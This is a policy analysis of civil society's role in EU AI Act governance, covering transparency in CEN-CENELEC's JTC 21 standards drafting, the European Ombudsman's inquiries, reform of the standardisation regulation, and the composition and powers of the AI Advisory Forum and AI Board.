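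Outsiders cannot check the results because they are on a CEN-CENELEC platform that requires a login. Even the Commission cannot easily verify them, since the platform records which national body appointed an expert but not the expert's employer. CEN and CENELEC could resolve this by publishing the number of experts in each category and the response rate, without naming anyone.

### What civil society does in the committee

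Some civil society groups are deeply involved. ANEC has experts in all the working groups, and in April 2025 it held the first meeting of its own task force on AI and consumers. It also developed a checklist for judging whether a draft standard protects fundamental rights and presented it at a public webinar that October. The environmental organisation ECOS mostly monitors the work.

ETUC leads the Inclusiveness task group, which ran the questionnaire. ETUC and Small Business Standards (SBS), the Annex III organisation for small firms, proposed the group, and JTC 21 set it up in January 2023. An ANEC representative now co-chairs its monthly meetings. The group's newsletter has about 500 subscribers and is one of the few public sources on the drafts' progress.

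Groups outside Annex III also contribute, including 5Rights, which works on children's rights online; Equinet, a network of national equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that clearly more experts in law and fundamental rights were involved than in work on other product safety laws. That may well be true, but the comparison sets a low standard because those laws mostly concern physical hazards.

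SBS has the most powerful post of any Annex III organisation, as chair of the working group writing the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. It may well resist the largest companies, but it represents businesses that will have to comply, so its post does not give consumers or workers a voice.

SBS also receives the most EU money, an average of €1.65 million a year from the Commission, compared with €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC. These grants cover all standardisation, not only AI. A Commission evaluation in June 2025 found that EU funding offset most of the organisations' costs. Other groups can apply for separate grants, including from StandICT.eu, a scheme that pays individual experts.

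The same evaluation found that, even with funding, Annex III organisations struggle with long procedures, the cost of taking part, the governance of standards bodies, and a shortage of people who know how standardisation works. Participation is also patchy at national level, where voting power lies. In 2023, Galvagna's interviewees had already described the time commitment, the complexity of the process and industry's dominance as prohibitive barriers.

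Confidentiality makes the shortage of expertise worse. Under CEN-CENELEC rules, working documents should not leave the bodies that cooperate in the work. A rights group's expert is therefore not supposed to send an early draft to an outside discrimination lawyer, or to people a system might harm, to ask what is missing. Those outsiders can comment at the public enquiry, but by then the experts drafting the standard have already agreed a text.

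### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025, a month after its complaint about the Code's consultants. It argued that the Commission was failing to apply principles of openness and accountability to standards that have legal force. It wanted the Commission to introduce rules like those for its own expert groups, which would mean publishing the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, requiring consultants to declare their interests and clients, making minutes and working documents public, and improving the balance of interests.

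Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions and requested to inspect documents, including a list of members with their affiliations. She also challenged the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it.

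In its reply, the Commission retreated somewhat from that statement. It accepted that it had a "central role" before, during and after drafting. But it maintained that standard-setting is a private, market-driven activity based on consensus, and that it may not interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. It defended industry's involvement by arguing that drafting needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards.

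The Commission also rejected the comparison with expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It argued that such a rule would exclude AI providers from JTC 21 and deprive it of the expertise it needs. This is a good argument against a strict conflict-of-interest rule, but not against publishing affiliations. The Commission's public register covers the Advisory Forum, including its AI providers, so the Commission can evidently disclose who its advisers are without excluding companies.

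The Commission replied that it would have to assess how publishing membership and documents would affect CEN-CENELEC's business model, since standards bodies earn money by selling standards. That concern is reasonable for drafts, which contain much of the text that customers later buy, but it is much weaker for a list of members' employers.

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the minutes of JTC 21's meetings and the experts' affiliations. The Commission replied in August that it did not hold them and so could not release them. Yet it had explained in January that members can find the minutes of each meeting in JTC 21's folders on the CEN-CENELEC platform, and a few officials have access to those folders. Corporate Europe Observatory did not use its legal option to ask the Commission to reconsider.

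By April 2026 Anjinho thought several points were clearer, including how officials monitor the work and try to make it inclusive, but she was not satisfied about transparency. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked for a meeting on whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

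Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises her reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and it is working to increase civil society participation. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get standards bodies to open up their procedures, and suggested several ways to do so. Her news release two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), leads with that request.

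The campaigners therefore lost to the Commission on the main charge but got support for part of their case. The suggestions do not bind the Commission, and following them would mean urging private bodies to change their own rules.

### What the two court judgments settle

Both sides relied on two EU Court of Justice judgments. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, even though a private body writes it. The Commission must subject the drafting to "detailed monitoring" and check that the final text meets the legal requirements before it publishes a reference to the standard. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that have become part of EU law, so that people can read the rules that apply to them.

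Neither judgment gives civil society a seat or a vote. Anjinho noted in April that the Court also did not decide whether the public may see the agendas, minutes and lists of participants from the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the drafting process must be open too, because the standards have legal effect. The Commission argues that a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites the finished standard, and concludes that *Public.Resource.Org* cannot create an overriding public interest in disclosing the preparatory documents.

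The Commission is right that a draft is not yet law, but there could still be an overriding public interest in disclosing the minutes, for example because the finished standard will affect people's rights. It would take another court case to find out. Until then, the public has a right to read an AI standard only once it applies, which is too late to influence the wording.

### Reform of the standardisation law

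ANEC and BEUC want to change the 2012 regulation and rename it the "Standardisation Governance Act". Their most far-reaching proposal is to keep some subjects out of harmonised standards, including the interpretation of ethical values and of rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. They took this idea partly from DIN's own rules. They also want the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of its impact assessments, to examine whether a planned law is precise enough to rely on standards.

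Under such a rule, JTC 21 could not decide what counts as unlawful bias in hiring software. Legislators or the Commission would have to decide, which would be more democratic but probably slower, and companies already complain about waiting for guidance. The Commission could write common specifications, its fallback if standards fall short, and Galvagna recommended considering them for the rights questions that standards fail to answer. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write any, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

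Other proposals would strengthen civil society within the existing system. Annex III organisations would gain enough public funding to do their work properly and the right to chair technical committees. The Commission could name additional groups in each request, and these would have free access to the drafting as long as they contributed actively. This would help with AI in particular, because none of the four Annex III organisations specialises in discrimination, privacy or children's rights. A new board in the Commission, with experts from many disciplines, would help assess the drafts. The two organisations' summary of recommendations does not include a vote on standards.

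On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation to replace the 2012 one. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes openness in technology. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the Commission wants to cut the average time for making a standard from six years to four. The regulation would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission can use common specifications, and let other standards organisations contribute. Companies could also use interim results to help show that they comply, which might give some weight to texts that outsiders can still try to change.

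*EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Commission also promises wider participation, but for smaller firms. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, so ANEC and BEUC can press for amendments. Any gains may come too late for the first AI standards, which JTC 21 is writing under the 2012 rules.

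## Should civil society have more than an advisory role?

EDRi, AlgorithmWatch and BEUC have made surprisingly modest requests about AI Act governance. All three signed the April 2026 letter about the delayed Advisory Forum. ECNL (2026) and the other signatories asked for faster and more open work on setting up the Forum. They also asked for "concrete measures" to help civil society take part in implementing and enforcing the Act, but did not list them. Finally, they asked the AI Office to follow the principles of the EU's recent Civil Society Strategy, which include predictability, transparency and inclusivity.

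The three groups' other demands are mostly about enforcement and the content of the rules. In September 2025, 31 organisations complained that almost no member state had named its national authorities by the deadline, according to EDRi's *The European Commission and Member States must keep AI Act national implementation* (2025). In *Next steps AI Omnibus* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC wanted legislators to set out the AI Office's enforcement powers in the Act itself, instead of leaving most of the detail to implementing acts, which the Commission adopts later. AlgorithmWatch and its partners made demands about the guidelines on prohibited uses.

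None of the three appears to be campaigning for a vote on the AI Board. The April signatories did not ask for a vote, a fixed share of Forum seats, the right to issue opinions unprompted, a requirement that the Commission reply, observer status or pay. ECNL complains that only a fifth of the seats go to public interest groups, which implies that it wants them to have a larger share, and its recommendations on the Forum's rules may go further than the letter.

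Most of these reforms would not require a change to the Act:

| Reform | Position now | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed share of Forum seats | "Balanced" membership, with no percentages | A Commission decision when it next appoints members; an amendment to make it permanent |
| Own-initiative opinions | Opinions only on request | An amendment, or perhaps a standing request from the Commission or the Board |
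| Duty to answer advice | None | A promise from the Commission; an amendment to make it binding |
| Observer status at the AI Board | Possible, but the known observers are public bodies | Agreement of the AI Office, the Commission's services and the Board, under the 2024 rules |
| Paid participation | Forum members are unpaid | Money from the Commission |
| Vote on the AI Board | One vote per member state | An amendment |

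Observer status may be harder to get than the table suggests. According to the minutes in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), the secretariats of the European Parliament's consumer protection and civil liberties committees asked in March 2025 to observe the Board, and the members decided to analyse the request further. At the same meeting they let the European Forum for Innovation Facilitators, a network of financial supervisors, observe the sub-group on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised schemes for testing AI systems. Moldova later became an observer of the Board itself, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*. The Board is therefore willing to admit outsiders, but its hesitation over Parliament's own staff suggests that a trade union would probably wait a long time.

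### Who speaks for the people affected?

Companies and officials do most of the drafting, yet a badly written rule harms the people who lose a job or a benefit because of a faulty AI system. The April signatories included the European Disability Forum, the European Network Against Racism and the European Council of Autistic People. Such groups can tell officials how a system treats people who would never hear about a Brussels consultation.

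The usual objection is that nobody elected these groups. They choose their own causes, and they may not share the views of the people they speak for, let alone those of the general public. A consumer may prefer a cheaper product to a stricter safety rule, and a patient may want a diagnostic tool sooner than a privacy group would like.

The objection applies to some groups more than others. The April signatories wrote of organisations "representing or working with" the communities most affected, but an organisation can work with a community without representing it. A trade union's members can vote out its leaders, while a think tank that understands discrimination just as well may answer only to its board and funders. The Commission could ask every applicant for a Forum seat whom it represents and how those people can hold it to account, and publish the answers. It should ask trade associations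 the same questions, since a federation dominated by its largest members may not speak for small firms.

The lack of an electoral mandate is a good reason to deny civil society organisations a vote, but a poor reason to deny them an advisory seat. The companies on the Forum are not elected either. An adviser needs relevant knowledge and a declared interest, and officials remain free to disagree. If civil society had a vote, someone would have to decide which of hundreds of organisations could cast it and on whose behalf.

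### Would more seats help groups with few staff?

Siemens spends at least €3.5 million a year on lobbying the EU, according to The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), a letter from four campaign groups. That is about two and a half times the average annual grant the Commission gives ANEC to represent consumers across all European standardisation. The figures cover different activities, but they give an idea of the gap between one large company and the main consumer group in standard-setting.

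More seats would not close this gap and could widen it, because each seat takes up more of a small group's staff time. Non-profits could hold a third of the seats and still write very little of the advice.

Paying non-profit members for their time would address the problem more directly, but could make groups reluctant to criticise the institution that pays them. BEUC's example offers some reassurance, since the EU co-funded its April paper on the Omnibus and BEUC has still been openly sceptical of the Commission's proposals. But BEUC is large and well established, and a small group with one grant might be more cautious. Foundations are another source of money. In its report on enforcing the Act, the European AI & Society Fund (2024) described the skills that civil society would need at each stage and how funders could help. However, foundations can withdraw when their priorities change.

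### Does outside knowledge require a seat?

Officials need outside help. At the March 2025 meeting, AI Board members said they had limited resources and struggled to find technical expertise as they set up their national authorities. Companies can supply much of that expertise, but they have less reason to point out a gap in the rules that benefits them.

In the consultation on prohibited uses that closed in December 2024, for example, AlgorithmWatch and its partners urged the AI Office to make clear that comparatively simple systems can fall under the Act. A simple scoring formula can wrongly mark a family as likely fraudsters just as a complex model can, and a narrow definition of AI would leave that family without the Act's protection. In ARTICLE 19's *Human rights must be at the heart of the upcoming Commission guidelines*, the coalition also warned of loopholes in policing and migration,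 where the people affected often cannot easily complain.

But the groups made these points without a seat. AlgorithmWatch welcomed the Commission's official request for input. If the aim is only to get information to officials, a well-run public consultation may be enough, and it reaches many more people than a forum of 179.

A seat lets its holder ask why officials rejected a suggestion, and hear and answer a company's objection before the text is final. That advantage disappears if officials collect opinions but never respond to them. Requiring officials to give reasons would therefore improve the rules more than adding a few seats. It would also take fairly little work, because the Commission could answer the main points of each formal opinion without replying to every member.

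### Elected governments and Parliament

Supporters of a stronger role argue that people are more likely to accept rules if those affected had a fair hearing. Opponents reply that the AI Act already has a democratic basis, because Parliament and the member states adopted it, and national governments, which voters can remove, send representatives to the AI Board. They also argue that a campaign group that lost an argument in Parliament should not get a second chance in an advisory body.

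The reply is persuasive on matters the legislators settled, but weaker where they left questions open, as they did with bias and much of the detail on general-purpose models. Someone has to make those choices after the vote, when companies also reopen arguments they lost. Parliament has little say by then, as the MEPs who objected to the Code found, and its committee secretariats had trouble getting even a non-speaking place at the AI Board.

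BEUC's position on the AI Office suggests that civil society and Parliament need not be rivals. BEUC asked for the Office's powers to be set out in the Act so that elected legislators, rather than officials, would make more of the decisions. That would leave fewer political choices for advisers to dispute.

A vote on the AI Board would be hard to reconcile with this argument. A consumer body's vote would count as much as Germany's or Malta's, and industry would have an obvious claim to a vote too. Civil society might then face a coalition of companies and sympathetic governments in a body that only gives advice anyway. Observer status would avoid this problem and still offer most of the practical benefit, because civil society could hear the governments' reasoning and respond to it.

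### Confidentiality and speed

Some of the AI Office's investigations have to stay confidential, so outsiders should not sit in on them. They may involve trade secrets or an unpatched weakness in a model, and a company that learns what investigators suspect could prepare its defence or destroy evidence.

Concerns about confidentiality apply to companies at least as much as to non-profits. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have seats on the Forum, and each would learn more from a rival's test results than a consumer group would. Officials should handle individual cases alone, but outsiders can comment on general guidance without seeing anyone's files. The AI Board's 2024 rules already allow this division, since the chair can exclude observers from an agenda item.

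Speed is a more serious concern. The Forum needed almost five months after its first meeting to adopt rules and elect co-chairs, and a larger body would probably be slower still. To give registered non-profits a third of the appointed seats, which now number 174, the Commission could add 33 non-profit members, for a total of 207, or keep the total and give 22 existing seats to non-profits. The second option would not slow the Forum down, but 22 other members would lose their places.

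Deadlines can also keep civil society input from slowing the Board's work. Under the AI Board's rules, published by the European Commission, members receive documents at least seven days before a meeting, or three in urgent cases. An observer could comment within the same week without delaying anyone. A small non-profit would struggle to consult its members in that time, but governments struggle too. In March 2025, several Board members wanted longer consultation periods and more consultation of member states.

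Campaign groups do not generally favour slow enforcement either. EDRi and its allies wanted national authorities in place sooner, and BEUC welcomed additional supervision and enforcement powers for the AI Office. The delays they complained about in 2025 occurred before civil society had any seats on the Forum.

### When a seat lends approval

Some doubts about formal seats come from civil society itself. If a rights group sits on a body that approves a weak text, officials can say they consulted rights groups, and the group may find it harder to criticise the result. ECNL took a seat on the Forum, but in July 2026 it asked whether the Commission would treat the Forum as "box-ticking", or whether the Forum would become "another lobbying avenue for AI businesses".

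This worry resembles the one that divided groups during the drafting of the Code, but it is harder to resolve in a permanent body. Walking out of a drafting process attracts attention once, whereas a group that leaves the Forum gives up two years of access, and the Commission may appoint someone else.

The risk depends largely on the rules for dissent. If the Forum can publish only a single agreed opinion, an outvoted consumer group will appear to support it. Letting members attach a minority view would allow the group to take part and still disagree in public. This would place almost no burden on the Commission, and it would also protect companies, which could be outvoted on some questions.

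### How the food and securities regulators do it

Two EU agencies give outside interests a stronger role than the AI Act's Forum does. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks in the food chain, gives them a vote. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) gives them only advisory seats, but with much firmer rights than the Forum's members have.

| | EFSA management board | ESMA stakeholder group | AI Act Advisory Forum |
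|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 35 voting members | 30 | 174, plus five permanent members |
| Outside interests | One seat each for consumers, environmental groups, farmers and industry | 13 for financial firms; 13 for employees, consumers, other users and small businesses; 4 for academics | "Balanced", with no fixed shares |
| Main power | Votes on budget, work programme and senior appointments | Advice, including on its own initiative | Advice on request |
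| Response to advice | Not applicable | ESMA must publish how it took advice into account | No duty |

EFSA's board offers only limited support for giving civil society a vote. Its members vote on how to run the agency, while independent scientists decide its advice on substances such as pesticides and additives. Consumer and environmental groups together have two of the 35 votes. The four outside interests on the board had more weight when they held four of 15 seats, before a 2019 reform gave every member state its own seat. The AI Office has no equivalent board because it is part of the Commission, so copying EFSA would mean turning the Office into a separate agency, a very large reform to give civil society two votes.

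ESMA's stakeholder group is a better model. Its fixed seat numbers prevent financial firms from having a majority, although the 13 seats on the other side also cover small businesses, which are not civil society in the sense used here. When ESMA drafts technical rules, it must ask the group for advice. If members disagree, a third of them, or the members from a single category, can issue separate advice. ESMA must also compensate members from non-profit organisations, but not those from industry. These rules answer several of the objections above without giving the group a vote on ESMA's decisions.

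Formal rights do not prove influence. To measure influence, researchers would have to compare ESMA's drafts before and after the group's advice and rule out other causes of any changes, such as national regulators who wanted the same thing. ESMA's duty to explain its response at least makes that comparison possible. An outsider studying the Forum may see only the opinion and the final text.

### Do formal seats offset informal access?

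Companies can reach the Commission without going through advisory bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings about AI between senior Commission officials and outside interests in 2023, when legislators were still negotiating the Act. Companies and trade associations had 84 of them, civil society had 12, and academics or research institutes had one.

The count predates the Forum and does not measure what anyone achieved. Far more companies than non-profits work on AI, officials may have asked for some of the meetings, and one well-prepared meeting can matter more than ten routine ones. But the ratio is so lopsided that the Forum's legal minimum of two plenary meetings a year could hardly make up for it. The Commission's smaller gatherings raise a similar concern. According to the European Ombudsman's *Areas of work*, Anjinho opened an inquiry in July 2026 into the transparency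 of the "reality checks", the type of meeting at which the Commission had discussed the Omnibus with mostly industry representatives.

The most contested case is the European Commission's appointment of Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens' supervisory board, as its Special Envoy for Industrial AI on 3 June 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, he advises President Ursula von der Leyen and Vice-President Virkkunen directly, without pay, until 31 March 2027. He will write a report with recommendations. His remit covers data centres, chips, large language models and how innovation fits with EU legislation.

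A week later, Corporate Europe Observatory, Transparency International EU, LobbyControl and The Good Lobby asked the Commission to revoke the appointment. They pointed out that Siemens had lobbied to take AI in particular industrial sectors out of the AI Act. They also wrote that Snabe still owned more than $4 million of shares in the AI company C3.ai, and sat on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies power to data centres, and Temasek, an investment fund with stakes in Amazon and Nvidia. Bertuzzi reported in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026) that 41 centre-left MEPs had also raised concerns.

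In response to the general criticism, the Commission said that it had checked for conflicts of interest before the appointment, and that Snabe had experience that its own staff did not have to the same extent. He suspended his roles at C3.ai and Google Cloud during his term. Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026) reports that safeguards also cover his return to industry.

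The Commission's rules require it to ensure that a special adviser's duties do not conflict with their outside activities. Suspending two advisory roles does not address Snabe's link to Siemens, which has a direct interest in how the Act treats industrial AI. An envoy for industrial AI needs to know about industry to be useful, but the Commission could have taken evidence from Snabe as one industry witness among several. Alternatively, it could have restricted his remit to subjects that don't affect Siemens, though that would have left him with much less to do.

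By September the four groups had received no answer to their letter, according to *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026). MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026) reports that Anjinho opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to put this right. The case announced in November concerns the appointment itself, and whether the Commission followed its staff rules and its rules on special advisers, according to the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026). No finding appears to be public, and an inquiry does not show that the Commission broke those rules.

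Snabe has no vote either, but he has a mandate to make recommendations to two of the Commission's most senior politicians. The Forum's 36 non-profit members belong to a body that can advise only when asked. An advisory role can evidently be strong if the adviser has direct access and can choose what to raise. More Forum seats would not give civil society that access or reveal what companies tell the Commission in private. To do both, the Commission would have to publish fuller records of its meetings on the Act and offer civil society a comparable hearing before it settles a text.
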